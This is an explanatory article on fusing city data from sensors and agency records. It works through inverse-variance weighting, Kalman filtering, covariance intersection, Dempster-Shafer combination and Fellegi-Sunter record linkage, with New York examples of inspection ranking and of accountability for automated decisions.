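# Combining city data across sensors and agencies: the methods, and accountability for the automated decisions that follow

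## What it means to combine a city's data

A city government collects data as a by-product of its ordinary work. Detectors in the road count vehicles, water meters record how much each property uses, operators type up emergency calls, and clerks keep registers of property, taxes and permits. Agencies have mostly kept this data to themselves, but many cities now combine it and use it to time traffic signals, choose buildings to inspect, send out police and flag individuals for attention.

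Data fusion is the combining of several data sources into one estimate, record or prediction that no single source gives. Specialists have never settled on a standard definition. *Contemporary Survey on Multisource Information Fusion for Smart Sustainable Cities* (Orchi, Diallo and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to the late 1970s and gives four definitions. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), five of the people who shaped the field's main model, give a much shorter one in *Evolution of the JDL Model*, where they define fusion as combining data "to estimate entity states". An entity can be a bus, a building or a whole district, and its state is whatever someone wants to know about it, such as its position or its risk of fire. They use "data fusion" for every variety. The narrower term "sensor fusion" is still useful when the sources are instruments measuring the same quantity or object,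 as when a radar and a camera both track one car.

City data often lack that common object. In *Methodologies for Cross-Domain Data Fusion*, Zheng (2015) contrasts two situations. In the first, three companies each hold a list of Beijing's restaurants and shops, and fusion means finding the duplicates and merging the lists. In the second, a planner wants to know a district's function, that is, whether people mainly live, work or shop there. Traffic conditions, shop locations and census figures are all relevant, but they describe stretches of road, shops and neighbourhoods respectively, so there are no duplicates to merge. The planner has to analyse each source separately and combine the findings. A district's function is also harder to check than a merged restaurant entry, which anyone can verify by visiting the restaurant. Much of what cities want to predict is similarly hard to check.

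### Sharing, linking, displaying and fusing

Data sharing, record linkage and dashboards are different things, though people use the terms loosely as if they were the same. New York adopted all three within a few years, which makes the differences easy to see.

Data sharing gives one agency access to another's data without combining anything. In *NYC by the Numbers* (2013), the NYC Mayor's Office of Data Analytics counted more than 200 automated exchanges among city agencies, utilities and other bodies. The Fire Department used one of them to send its violation notices to the Environmental Control Board in a day or two, while the manual process had taken up to 30 days. The board received the same notices sooner, but the exchange added no information about the buildings.

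Record linkage means deciding whether records in different databases concern the same person, vehicle or address. A New York emergency call passes through several computer systems with no identifier common to all of them. Analysts at the office matched the records on time, location, type of incident and the call taker's identification number, which let them trace more than 95 percent of events. After linking the records, they could calculate how long the city took from the start of a call to the arrival of help, a figure the city had never had.

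A dashboard puts sources side by side and leaves the viewer to combine them. The office and Palantir, a data-analysis company, piloted a tablet application that showed inspectors what the city knew about an address. It was up to the inspector to decide whether a tax lien and a run of complaints, for example, meant that the building was dangerous.

Software ranked buildings for the Fire Department to inspect. The order matters because the department has authority to inspect about 300,000 buildings but proactively visits more than 25,000 a year. An early ranking weighted warning signs by what a focus group thought important, and it performed about as well as a random order. The analytics office then reweighted the signs using a record of past fires. By the office's own account, inspecting the top quarter of the new list would find about 70 percent of the dangerous buildings. The office had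 tuned the model on past fires, and its figure measures how well the list finds dangerous buildings, not how many fires the visits prevented.

### Three kinds of city data

Most city data are instrument readings, event reports or administrative records.

| | Transport | Utilities | Public safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument readings | Vehicle counts from a road detector | Hourly flow through a water meter | Number plates and times from a roadside camera |
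| Event reports | A driver's report of a broken signal | A call about a burst main | An emergency call |
| Administrative records | Vehicle registrations | Customer accounts | Fire-inspection histories |

Instruments record whether or not anything notable happens, and they tend to fail mechanically, by drifting, jamming or losing power. An event report exists only because somebody noticed something and passed it on, so its value depends on what that person could see. When New Yorkers call 311, the city's non-emergency line, about a dead streetlight, the light is almost always out. When they report an illegal conversion, a home that a landlord has subdivided or let in violation of the building code, they are usually guessing from the street. According to the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics, fewer than eight in 100 of those complaints turn up a condition dangerous enough for the city to clear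 the premises. An absence of complaints is also ambiguous, since it may mean that the building is safe or that its tenants are afraid to call.

Administrative records are those that agencies create to license, tax, pay or employ. They tend to be precise about what the agency needed and vague about the rest. A property register, for example, lists the owner and the lawful use, but not who lives in the basement. Analysts often need to use administrative records with another kind of data. For a study of New York's ambulance service, the New York City Independent Budget Office (2026) used dispatch records, which are event reports, alongside the city's personnel data and published management reports.

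### The keys that join them

To combine sources, an analyst needs a key, which is something the sources have in common. In city data, the key is nearly always a place, a time, a person or a vehicle.

City records are matched mainly by location, which agencies record in different ways. Michael Flowers, who ran New York's analytics office, gives an example in *Beyond Open Data*, a chapter of *Beyond Transparency*. The Parks Department removes a fallen tree, and the Transportation Department repairs the pavement the next day. One department may record the spot by a mapping code and the other by its cross streets, in which case the city cannot tell that the two jobs are related. His team converted every location to the nearest building number or tax-lot number, but the two are not interchangeable. UNHP, a Bronx housing organisation, points out in its *Introduction* to researching a building that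 all the buildings in a public housing development share one lot number, and that much of the available data carries only the lot number. A complaint about one tower is then linked to every tower on the site.

Differences in timekeeping also cause problems, though they are harder to notice. The man who handles video requests for the transit agency TriMet told Joshua Cohen of Fat Pencil Studio that most of its cameras take their time from a network and agree closely with police dispatch records. But maintenance staff set the clocks on some older light-rail recorders by hand, and those can drift, so he works out the error each time he downloads a video. Even with accurate clocks, agencies' times aren't comparable if they start timing at different moments. *The Fourth Urban Revolution*, in City Journal, reported that New York's Fire Department used to start timing an ambulance when it received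 the call transferred by the police, which left out the time the police had taken to transfer it.

Agencies can also record the same event under different categories. In June 2013 a driver on Manhattan's Upper West Side hit and killed a four-year-old girl. The police dispatcher entered the call under a code for assisting a police officer. According to the New York City Department of Investigation's *Report Regarding the Emergency Response to Accident Involving Ariel Russo* (2013), the separate ambulance system first listed the call as a police-assistance job of priority 7. About twenty seconds later, when a dispatcher read the attached note, it became a struck pedestrian of priority 3. The coding did not cause the four-minute delay that the investigators examined, during which a dispatcher had left the call unopened. But an analyst who later counted pedestrian accidents by code would find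 this one in the ambulance records and miss it in the police records.

Records of people and vehicles are hard to match because names change, agencies issue their own client numbers, and owners move plates from one car to another. Deciding which near-matches to accept is a statistical problem with its own methods.

Each agency built its system for its own task and at a different time, so these differences are not all due to sloppiness. Some parts of New York's emergency network were decades old when others were a year old. Flowers calls the resulting vocabularies the product of "reasonable, rational evolution". They suit the tasks they were built for but may not suit new ones. After Hurricane Sandy, thousands of people reported fallen trees to 911, but the tree crews took their work from 311. Analysts had to write a program that searched the operators' notes, located each tree and rewrote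 the report in a form the 311 system could accept.

### Levels of fusion

The best-known scheme for sorting fusion tasks comes from a group under the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a United States defence body, which drew it up in the late 1980s for tactical military use. Its third level originally concerned "threats", and later versions speak of impacts or outcomes so that the scheme fits civilian work too. With a traffic jam as the illustration, the levels in the revised model run as follows:

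- Level 0, signals: cleaning up the raw pulses from a detector in the road.
- Level 1, individual objects: estimating where one bus is and how fast it is moving.
- Level 2, situations: working out how objects relate, for instance that the bus and the forty cars behind it are all waiting for the same stalled lorry.
- Level 3, outcomes: predicting that the queue will block the fire station's exit within ten minutes.
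- Level 4, the system itself: estimating how well the system is performing, for instance whether a detector has slipped out of alignment.

Software does not have to work through the levels in order. Knowing that there is a queue can help it interpret a faint detector signal, so information passes down the levels as well as up. Steinberg and colleagues readily admit of the scheme that "We made it up", and defend it as a help to people designing systems. It also gives a rough idea of how easily a result can be checked. Someone can go and look at the bus, but a prediction about the fire station can't be confirmed for ten minutes, and if the city clears the road in response, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

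Engineers also classify fusion by the stage at which they combine the sources. Orchi and colleagues distinguish data-level, feature-level and decision-level fusion. A building's fire alarm, for example, could combine the raw readings from its smoke and heat sensors (data-level), combine summaries of those readings, such as how fast the temperature is rising (feature-level), or classify each sensor's readings separately as "fire" or "no fire" and take a vote (decision-level).

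### Automated decisions and decision support

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes, or effectively makes because staff follow its output. Decision support is computer output that a person is meant to weigh before deciding. Real systems often shift between the two.

At an adaptive traffic signal, detectors measure the queue on each approach, software estimates which approach needs the green most, and the lights change without anyone reviewing the choice. Engineers decided beforehand how long pedestrians get to cross and how heavily a full bus counts against a car, and those decisions apply to everyone who uses the junction. An operator in a control room may also be able to take over. Goldsmith and Yang (2025) argue more generally, in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, that AI tools mostly move officials' discretion, meaning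 their freedom to choose among courses of action, from one level of an institution to another.

New York's Department of Buildings receives more than 18,000 illegal-conversion complaints a year, and the analytics office built a filter that marks those most likely to be serious as high risk before they reach the inspectors. The office estimated that the department could catch 70 percent of the bad cases by targeting 30 percent of the complaints. Flowers stressed that inspectors "can still read and reorder" the list. He also argued that they would get to every complaint eventually, so the filter changed only whether they visited after three days or after thirty. That second argument is weakened by how often inspectors visit but can't get in. In *Data reveals Department of Buildings' struggle to inspect illegally converted homes*, CBS News reported that inspectors gained access in 29 to 34 percent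 of attempts in each of five recent years, down from about 47 percent in 2011.

At least one group of inspectors did reorder such lists. In *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022) studied a department that gave its restaurant inspectors lists mixing their own picks with those of two algorithms, one a simple average of past violations and the other a more elaborate model that also used Yelp reviews. Nobody told the inspectors that algorithms had chosen some of the restaurants. Both algorithms picked restaurants with over 50 percent more violations than the inspectors' choices had. The inspectors were nonetheless only half as likely to visit a restaurant that an algorithm had recommended as one they had ranked highly themselves, and the researchers found little sign that this served any other goal, such as shorter travel.

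Bail judges, by contrast, gave weight to an algorithm's recommendations. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient one increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. She suggests that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if things go wrong. Both inspectors and judges formally had the final say. To tell whether a system's output is advice or in effect the decision, one would have to find out how often staff depart from it and what consequences they face when they do.

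### Accountability

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. The forum need not impose them itself; an ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish anyone.

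Bovens insists that transparency is not accountability. Anyone can download the City of New York's *911 End-to-End Data*, a breakdown of police, fire and ambulance response times that the city was still updating in January 2026. A forum could use these figures, but publishing them does not oblige anyone to answer for a slow week. The New York City Comptroller came closer to accountability by auditing the Department of Buildings and reaching a judgement that the department can be made to answer. The *Audit of the New York City Department of Buildings' Enforcement* found that the department relied almost exclusively on 311 complaints, and that seven of the ten districts with the highest penalties in 2022 and 2023 had median incomes below the city's.

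### An example: ranking addresses for inspection

Suppose a city wants to rank addresses for safety inspection. It combines the water utility's meter readings, residents' complaints about buildings, and the fire department's call records. Unusually high water use may mean that more people live at an address than the building can safely hold. The utility files its data by customer account, the complaints line by street address, and the fire department by the building or junction where it sent a crew, so the city first converts all of them to one building number. It then computes a risk score for each address, a number that ranks places (or, in other systems, people) by how likely some outcome is. Inspectors receive the list each morning with the highest scores at the top, and they may change the order. An address can reach the top because a landlord has packed twenty people into a house with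 one exit, or because a leaking pipe raised its water use, feuding neighbours filed complaints, and a fire call for the building next door was matched to it by mistake.

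## Combining several measurements of the same thing

Fusion is simplest when two instruments measure the same quantity and disagree slightly. If certain assumptions hold, the best way to combine their readings can be derived in a few lines of algebra, but those assumptions often fail for city data.

### Inverse-variance weighting

Suppose a city wants to know the speed of traffic on a stretch of road. A wire loop under the surface gives 40 km/h, and data from drivers' phones give 34 km/h. An instrument's standard deviation is the typical size of its error, and its variance is the square of that. The loop's standard deviation is 4 km/h and the phone data's is 3 km/h, so the variances are 16 and 9.

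A plain average gives 37 km/h, but it treats the loop as if it were as accurate as the phones. A weighted average is w × 40 + (1 − w) × 34, where w is the loop's share. Assume that neither instrument is biased, meaning that its errors average out to zero, and that the errors are independent, so that knowing one would not help anyone guess the other. The variance of the weighted average is then

V = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂²

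where σ₁² is the loop's variance and σ₂² the phones'. V is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero:

2wσ₁² − 2(1 − w)σ₂² = 0, so w = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by σ₁²σ₂² gives

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Each reading therefore counts in proportion to the inverse of its variance. Putting this w back into V gives the variance of the fused estimate:

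1/V = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

The inverse of a variance is called the precision, or information, and the last formula means that precisions add. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that fusion in this form "reduces to summation" for any number of sensors.

In the example, the loop gets a weight of 9/25, or 0.36, and the phones get 0.64. The fused speed is 0.36 × 40 + 0.64 × 34, or about 36.2 km/h. Its variance is 144/25, or 5.76, so its standard deviation is 2.4 km/h, lower than either instrument's alone.

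The formula for V does not include the readings. If the phones had given 10 km/h, the fused speed would have been 20.8 km/h, still with a standard deviation of 2.4. The software therefore needs a separate check on the gap between the readings. Two such instruments should differ by about 5 km/h (the square root of 16 + 9), so a gap of 6 is ordinary and a gap of 30 means something is wrong. The loop may be broken, or a queue may cover half the stretch without having reached the loop. In the second case, the two instruments are measuring different things and their average is not much use.

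Averaging does not remove bias. If a loop always reads 5 km/h too high, the average of a thousand readings from it will also be 5 km/h too high. One remedy is to estimate the bias along with the speed, which requires another source to compare the loop with.

Adding a weak sensor to a strong one can improve accuracy only slightly. In *Multi-Observer Vehicle Localization Case Study with Roadside Radar and Connected Vehicle Sensing*, Pippuri, Jayawickrama and Ojala (2026) tracked a car through a Helsinki junction with a radar on a lamp post and a lidar, or laser scanner, on a second car. The root-mean-square position error, a typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was 3.27 m with the radar, 0.84 m with the lidar and 0.81 m with both, weighted by inverse variance. The formula above also gives 0.81 m for those two errors, but the exact match is partly luck, because the radar-only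 tracker had a usable position for the car only about a fifth of the time. The researchers also deleted the lidar's detections of the car for three to ten seconds at a time to simulate a blocked view. Even then, adding the radar gave slightly larger errors than extrapolating the car's path from the earlier lidar data.

### The Kalman filter

Traffic changes between measurements. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, handles this by repeating the weighted average at every time step. Instead of averaging two readings, it averages one new reading with a forecast based on the previous estimate.

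Take the number of cars queuing at a red light. Let x be the current estimate and P its variance. The predict step moves both forward in time:

x⁻ = x + u
P⁻ = P + Q

Here u is the change that detectors have counted, arrivals minus departures, and Q is the variance that miscounts and unseen turnings add. The forecast x⁻ is less certain than the estimate it started from. When a new measurement z arrives, with variance R, the update step corrects the forecast:

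K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R)
x = x⁻ + K(z − x⁻)
P = (1 − K)P⁻

K is the Kalman gain, the fraction of the gap between forecast and measurement that the filter closes. K is close to 0 when measurements are noisy (R is large), so the estimate stays near the forecast, and close to 1 when the forecast is poor.

In one example, the last estimate is 20 cars with a variance of 9. Detectors then count 12 cars arriving and 5 leaving, and Q is 7, so the forecast is 27 cars with a variance of 16. Positions reported by some of the cars suggest a queue of 22, with a variance of 9. The gain is 16/25, or 0.64, and the new estimate is 27 + 0.64 × (22 − 27), or 23.8 cars, with a variance of 5.76. The weights and final variance are the same as in the speed example because the update is inverse-variance weighting in another form. If no measurement arrives, the filter skips the update and the variance grows by Q at each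 step.

To estimate traffic between detectors, engineers divide the road into short cells and let x be a list of the density and speed in every cell. The formulas then use matrices:

Predict: x⁻ = Fx + Gu and P⁻ = FPFᵀ + Q
Update: K = P⁻Hᵀ(HP⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹, x = x⁻ + K(z − Hx⁻) and P = (I − KH)P⁻

F describes how traffic moves from cell to cell, G how outside changes such as new arrivals affect it, and H which cells have a sensor. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. P now also contains covariances, which measure how errors in different cells are related. Cars that leave one cell enter the next, so if the filter overestimates the number of cars in one cell, its estimate for the next cell is probably wrong too, and one measurement corrects both. Estimating the traffic on a whole road from measurements at a few points is called traffic state estimation.

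In *Distributed Traffic State Estimation in Connected Vehicle and Roadside Infrastructure Networks*, De Heij, Niazi and colleagues (2026) combined simulated roadside sensors and vehicle reports, using recorded tracks of 774 vehicles on 400 m of motorway near Cologne. They placed a sensor at each end of the stretch and had a random tenth of the vehicles report the density and speed around them. The average error in density and speed was 22.6 percent with the roadside sensors alone, 13.1 percent with the vehicles alone and 11.4 percent with both. On a simulated 2.5 km road, the errors were 26.5, 21.3 and 14.4 percent, so adding roadside sensors to the vehicle reports helped more where the reporting vehicles were farther apart. The errors would probably be larger in a real installation, because the researchers started the filter from the true state of the road.

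When a queue forms between two detectors several miles apart, no filter can correct for it until it reaches one of them. *Choosing models for network-wide freeway speed estimation and forecasting* (2026) compared methods on a network where a fifth of the interstate links had a detector. On the interstate links without one, the typical speed error was 5.43 mph using the historical average and 3.98 mph using the best methods. Most of the remaining error came from unusual congestion away from the detectors.

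### A field study in Rotterdam

*Q-Net* (Gao, Isufi and colleagues, 2025) estimates the length of queues on a main road leading to Rotterdam's Maastunnel. It uses vehicle counts taken every ten seconds by loops near the stop lines, and average speeds for each road segment, calculated every minute from vehicles' satellite positions. A radar measured the queues directly as a reference. The data cover 16 days, from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m.

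Many cars leave this road by an exit with no detector, so subtracting counted departures from arrivals gives a queue that grows all day. The researchers assumed that the road was clear at the start and end of each day and used the surplus in the count to work out how many cars left uncounted on average. Their Kalman filter then used the counts to predict the queue and the speeds to update that prediction. They also replaced the formula for the gain with a small neural network trained on the radar data.

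| Method | Data used | Typical error in queue length |
|---|---|---|
| Queue end from sudden drops in speed | Speeds | 200 m |
| Queue end from contours of equal speed | Speeds | 191 m |
| Extended Kalman filter with preset noise | Speeds and counts | 218 m |
| Q-Net without the counts | Speeds | 90 m |
| XGBoost, a general-purpose prediction method | Speeds and counts | 88 m |
| Q-Net | Speeds and counts | 87 m |
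| Q-Net with only the data available at the time | Speeds and counts | 101 m |

Q-Net's error is less than half that of the two methods that rely on speeds alone, but little of the improvement comes from adding counts as a second source. Without them, Q-Net's error rises by only about 3 m. Most of the gain seems to come from training on radar measurements, which XGBoost also had but the simple speed methods did not. The counts mainly helped with timing, because they change as soon as a queue starts to form, while the speed data lag. The radar measurements may also be unreliable. Gao and colleagues suspect a malfunction on a neighbouring road, where the radar never recorded an empty queue, even early in the morning.

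The extended Kalman filter, the standard version for measurements that are not a simple multiple of the state, performed worst. It used both sources but did worse than methods that used only one. Gao and colleagues attribute this to its preset noise levels, since the real noise changes through the day.

An error in Q or R can make a filter ignore good data. *FusionCore* (2026) describes this problem on a wheeled robot that drove around a campus with a satellite receiver. The receiver's stated standard deviation was 3 m. If that had been right in each direction, about one position in 250 would have been more than 10 m off, but on a typical run one in 20 was. The filter was set to reject any reading too far from its forecast, so it threw out valid positions and had to rely on counting wheel turns. It drifted off course by 32 m per kilometre on one run and 50 m per kilometre on another. The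 same filter worked on a day when the stated figure was accurate.

Researchers can sometimes calculate the noise as the data come in. In *Real-Time Turning Movement, Queue Length, and Traffic Density Estimation and Prediction*, Shafik and Rakha (2025) estimated how many vehicles turned each way at a junction in Orlando. They used drone footage and treated a random share of the cars as reporting vehicles. If a proportion p of n reporting cars turns left, the sampling variance of that proportion is p(1 − p)/n, and they used this to set the filter's noise at every step. The filter reduced the standard deviation of the error from 174.1 to 90.5 vehicles an hour when 5 percent of cars reported, and from 56.1 to 35.9 when 20 percent did. They recommend the filter when fewer than 30 percent of cars report, since above that the raw data are already good.

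### Counting one source twice

All these formulas assume that the errors in the measurements are independent. Errors from separate instruments can be slightly dependent. In Helsinki, for instance, the researchers used the lidar to align the radar's positions, and they acknowledge that the two may therefore share some error. The dependence is much stronger when agencies pass copies of the same report to one another.

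The effect of new evidence is easiest to work out in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If one house in 100 in a district has an illegal basement flat, the odds for any house are 1 to 99. Suppose a neighbour reports a flat at one house, and such reports are ten times likelier at houses that have one. The odds for that house become 10 to 99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9 percent.

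The neighbour called once, but the complaints line forwarded the complaint to both the buildings department and the fire department, and an analyst receives both departments' files. Software that treats the two entries as independent multiplies the odds by ten twice, raising them to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50 percent. A copy from a third agency would raise the odds to 1,000 to 99, or 91 percent, even though the only evidence is still the original call.

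If two neighbours noticed the flat separately, 50 percent is correct. If one called because the other had mentioned it, the correct figure is between 9 and 50 percent. The files are unlikely to show which happened.

Double counting a measurement distorts the stated error more than the estimate. Suppose the city buys speed data from two companies without knowing that both use the same phones, so the reading of 34 km/h is counted twice. The fused speed moves from 36.2 to 35.3 km/h, but the stated standard deviation falls from 2.4 to 1.9 km/h, even though the true figure rises to 2.5. Anyone who checked the estimate against actual speeds on the road would find it reasonable, but another system that relied on the stated error would give the estimate too much weight.

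### Covariance intersection

If the city knew how strongly two errors were correlated, it could correct the formula. Often it doesn't know. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in the 1990s, is a rule for that situation. It averages the precisions of two estimates instead of adding them. For estimates a and b, with covariance matrices A and B, the fused estimate c and its covariance C are

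C⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹
c = C(ωA⁻¹a + (1 − ω)B⁻¹b)

where ω is a number between 0 and 1, chosen to make C as small as possible, for instance by minimising the sum of its variances. As long as A and B do not understate the errors in a and b, C will not understate the error in c, whatever the correlation. Two copies of one reading give back the same reading with the same variance, as they should.

This method loses precision. When the quantity is a single number, the best ω selects the more precise source. The road speed estimate would be the phones' 34 km/h, with a standard deviation of 3, and the loop's reading would be ignored. If the loop and the phones are independent, combining their readings would have reduced the standard deviation to 2.4.

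Covariance intersection works better when each source is strong where the other is weak. Suppose one sensor locates a bus with a variance of 1 along the road and 9 across it, and another with a variance of 9 along the road and 1 across it. Setting ω to one half gives a combined variance of 1.8 in both directions. This is twice the 0.9 that would be justified if the sensors' errors were independent, but far lower than the 9 each sensor has in its weaker direction.

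Networks of sensors that exchange estimates need some protection against counting a measurement twice, because a car's own measurement can come back to it through its neighbours. De Heij and colleagues have each car and roadside unit average its neighbours' precision matrices with weights that add up to one. This has the same form as covariance intersection, except that the weights depend on how many neighbours each car or unit has and are not optimised.

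A similar method works for odds, with each likelihood ratio raised to a power and the powers adding up to one. With powers of one half, two copies of the tenfold report count as 10^½ × 10^½ = 10, so the probability stays at 9 percent. It also stays at 9 percent when two neighbours noticed the flat separately, although it should then be higher. A city that can identify copies, for example by an original reference number that every agency preserves, does better to delete them than to discount all its evidence this way.

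### Dempster-Shafer combination

Ordinary probability divides all its weight among single possibilities. The theory that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s also lets a source assign weight to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. A roadside camera that can tell large vehicles from cars, but not buses from lorries, might assign 0.7 to "bus or lorry" and 0.3 to "don't know".

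To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies the weights of every pair of statements and gives the product to whatever the two have in common. If a radio receiver puts 0.6 on "bus" and 0.4 on "don't know", the result with the camera is 0.6 for "bus", 0.28 for "bus or lorry" and 0.12 for "don't know". Some pairs have nothing in common, such as "bus" and "car". The rule discards their products and scales up the rest to add to one. In symbols,

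m(S) = [sum of m₁(X)m₂(Y) over all pairs whose overlap is S] / (1 − k)

where m is the weight and k is the total that the rule discards, a measure of the conflict between the sources.

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example meant to discredit this scaling. Two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and its product is 0.0001. The other products are discarded, and they sum to 0.9999, which is k. Dividing 0.0001 by 1 − k gives exactly 1, so the combined result assigns full certainty to a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

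Defenders of the rule reply that the problem is in the inputs. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it no weight, and the second did the same with meningitis. If both are certainly right to do so, only a tumour is left, and multiplying ordinary probabilities gives the same result. Real sources can be wrong, so Shafer discounts them before combining them, moving a share of each one's weight to "don't know". With a discount of 10 percent, meningitis and concussion get about 47 percent each and the tumour about 1 percent. Even with a discount of 1 percent, the tumour gets only 1.5 percent.

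This is a good reply, since hardly any source should have a weight of zero. But it answers only part of the objection, because the scaling still hides the conflict from anyone who sees only the final weights. A system that uses the rule should therefore also report k. Dempster's rule, like the Kalman filter, requires independent sources. If a source puts 0.6 on "bus" and 0.4 on "don't know", and the system receives that report twice, the weight on "bus" rises to 0.84.

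## Deciding whether two records concern the same person, vehicle or address

The formulas for combining measurements assume that the measurements concern the same thing. With administrative records, someone has to establish that first. For example, an ambulance log and a tax register may both list a J. Alvarez born in 1984, but at different addresses. Without a shared identification number, no one can tell from the two files whether this is one person who moved or two people.

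### Exact matching

The simplest approach is to join two records only when certain fields agree completely. England's hospital statistics relied on such a rule. Two admissions counted as the same patient's if sex and date of birth agreed and at least one of these conditions also held:

- the national patient numbers (NHS numbers) agreed;
- the hospital, its local patient number and the postcode agreed;
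- the postcodes agreed and the NHS numbers did not conflict.

*Data linkage errors in hospital administrative data* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2015) tested the rule on 166,406 admissions to children's intensive care. A national registry had already worked out which admissions belonged to the same child, using more identifiers and some manual review. The rule made a false match for 0.2 percent of the admissions that had no true match and missed 4.1 percent of those that had one. In a third of the missed matches, sex and date of birth agreed but the postcode and NHS number were each different or missing, as one would expect after a family moves. Three quarters of the false matches involved a missing NHS number. Same-sex twins who live together satisfy the postcode condition if one of them has no number on file.

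A plate-reader alert depends on an exact match on a single field. If the camera misreads one character, the software may miss a listed car or flag an unlisted one, and police have stopped innocent drivers after such false matches.

### The Fellegi-Sunter model

Most current software uses a method that tolerates some disagreement between records. Fellegi and Sunter's *A Theory for Record Linkage* (1969) assigns two probabilities to each field: m, the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and u, the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. The UK Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* describes m as largely a measure of data quality and u as a measure of coincidence.

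If a field agrees, the evidence for a match is the ratio m/u. If it disagrees, the evidence is (1 − m)/(1 − u). These are likelihood ratios, like the tenfold one for a neighbour's report of a basement flat, so software can multiply them across fields. It usually adds their logarithms instead, which is equivalent and gives each field a positive or negative weight.

Suppose that two records agree on surname and birth year but not on street:

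| Field | Result | Probability if same person | Probability if different people | Ratio | Weight (log₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | Agrees | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.49 |
| Birth year | Agrees | 0.95 | 0.02 | 47.5 | +5.57 |
| Street | Disagrees | 0.3 | 0.999 | 0.30 | −1.74 |
| Combined | | 0.26 | 0.0002 | 1,284 | +10.3 |

This combination is 1,284 times more likely if the records belong to one person than if they belong to two. Whether that proves a match depends on how many candidates there were.

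Suppose each file lists the same 100,000 people once. Each record in one file then has one true match among the 100,000 records in the other, so the prior odds that a random pair matches are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying these odds by 1,284 gives about 0.013, a probability of 1.3 percent. The probability is low because about 20 other people will share the person's surname and birth year by chance while living on another street (99,999 × 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.999), whereas the true match fits that description only about a quarter of the time.

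A rarer surname would be much stronger evidence of a match. If only one person in 10,000 had it, u would be 0.0001, the combined ratio would be about 128,000, and the probability would rise to 56 percent. Fellegi and Sunter's weights account for this by giving more weight to agreement on a rarer name. Rare combinations also make it possible to match anonymous travel traces to people.

### Two thresholds, with a clerk in between

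Fellegi and Sunter sort pairs by total weight. Pairs above an upper threshold become links, pairs below a lower threshold become non-links, and a clerk examines the rest. Whoever runs the linkage chooses two error rates: the share of non-matches the software may wrongly link, which fixes the upper threshold, and the share of true matches it may wrongly reject, which fixes the lower one. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same fields and error rates leaves fewer pairs to the clerk.

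That proof does not use the prior odds, because each error rate concerns only matches or only non-matches. A low error rate can therefore be misleading. A rule that linked every pair like the one in the table would wrongly link only 0.02 percent of non-matches, yet almost 99 percent of its links would be wrong. *Data linkage in medical research* therefore recommends checking both precision, the share of links that are correct, and the share of true matches found.

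Clerks are expensive and make mistakes. Eustat's *Record Linkage*, a set of lecture slides, describes an all-clerical operation that took 3,000 clerks six months and had a false-match rate of 5 percent. It compares this with a 1990 operation in which a computer matched 75 percent of the records, 200 clerks finished the work in six weeks, and the false-match rate was 0.2 percent.

### Blocking

Two files of 100,000 records make ten billion pairs, which is too many to compare. Blocking limits the comparison to pairs that have something in common.

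Suppose the software compares only people with the same day and month of birth, and that both files record this date correctly for 95 percent of true matches. The software now compares each person with about 274 strangers instead of 99,999. After allowing for the 5 percent of true matches it misses, the prior odds rise to about 1 to 288. Multiplying these by the same ratio of 1,284 gives odds of about 4.5 to 1 that the two records belong to one person, a probability of 82 percent.

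All of this improvement comes from the birthday, which the earlier comparison hadn't used. Blocking on birth year would also have raised the prior odds, but every remaining pair would then agree on birth year, so the 47.5 would have to be removed from the ratio and the result would again be 1.3 percent. Blocking on a field and also counting its weight uses the same evidence twice.

Blocking also loses matches. In this example, 5 percent of true matches are never compared, however well their other fields agree. The Ministry of Justice's *Choosing blocking rules to optimise runtime* recommends using roughly three to ten rules and comparing any pair that satisfies at least one. If one rule requires the same first name and date of birth, and another the same email address, both rules miss a true match only if there is an error in the email address and another in the name or date. That is less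 likely than a single error, though a clerk who records one field carelessly may well be careless with the next.

### Learning the probabilities without labelled pairs

If someone had already marked which pairs match, we could calculate m and u by counting, but then we wouldn't need the model.

Estimating u is fairly easy. Almost all random pairs from two large files are non-matches, so the share of random pairs with the same surname is close to u for surnames. Estimating m usually takes expectation-maximisation. The software starts with rough guesses for m and calculates each pair's probability of being a match. It then treats those probabilities as fractions of a match and recalculates m. Suppose three pairs have match probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, and the surname agrees in the first and third. The new m for surnames is (0.9 + 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.1), or 0.59. The software repeats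 both steps until the values barely change.

The probability that a field agrees in a true match (m) and in a non-match (u) can be estimated without knowing which pairs match, because true matches tend to agree on most fields at once and non-matches on few. Fellegi and Sunter showed that three independent fields are enough in principle. Counts of how often the fields agree, alone and together, give seven equations for seven unknowns: three values of m, three of u and the number of true matches.

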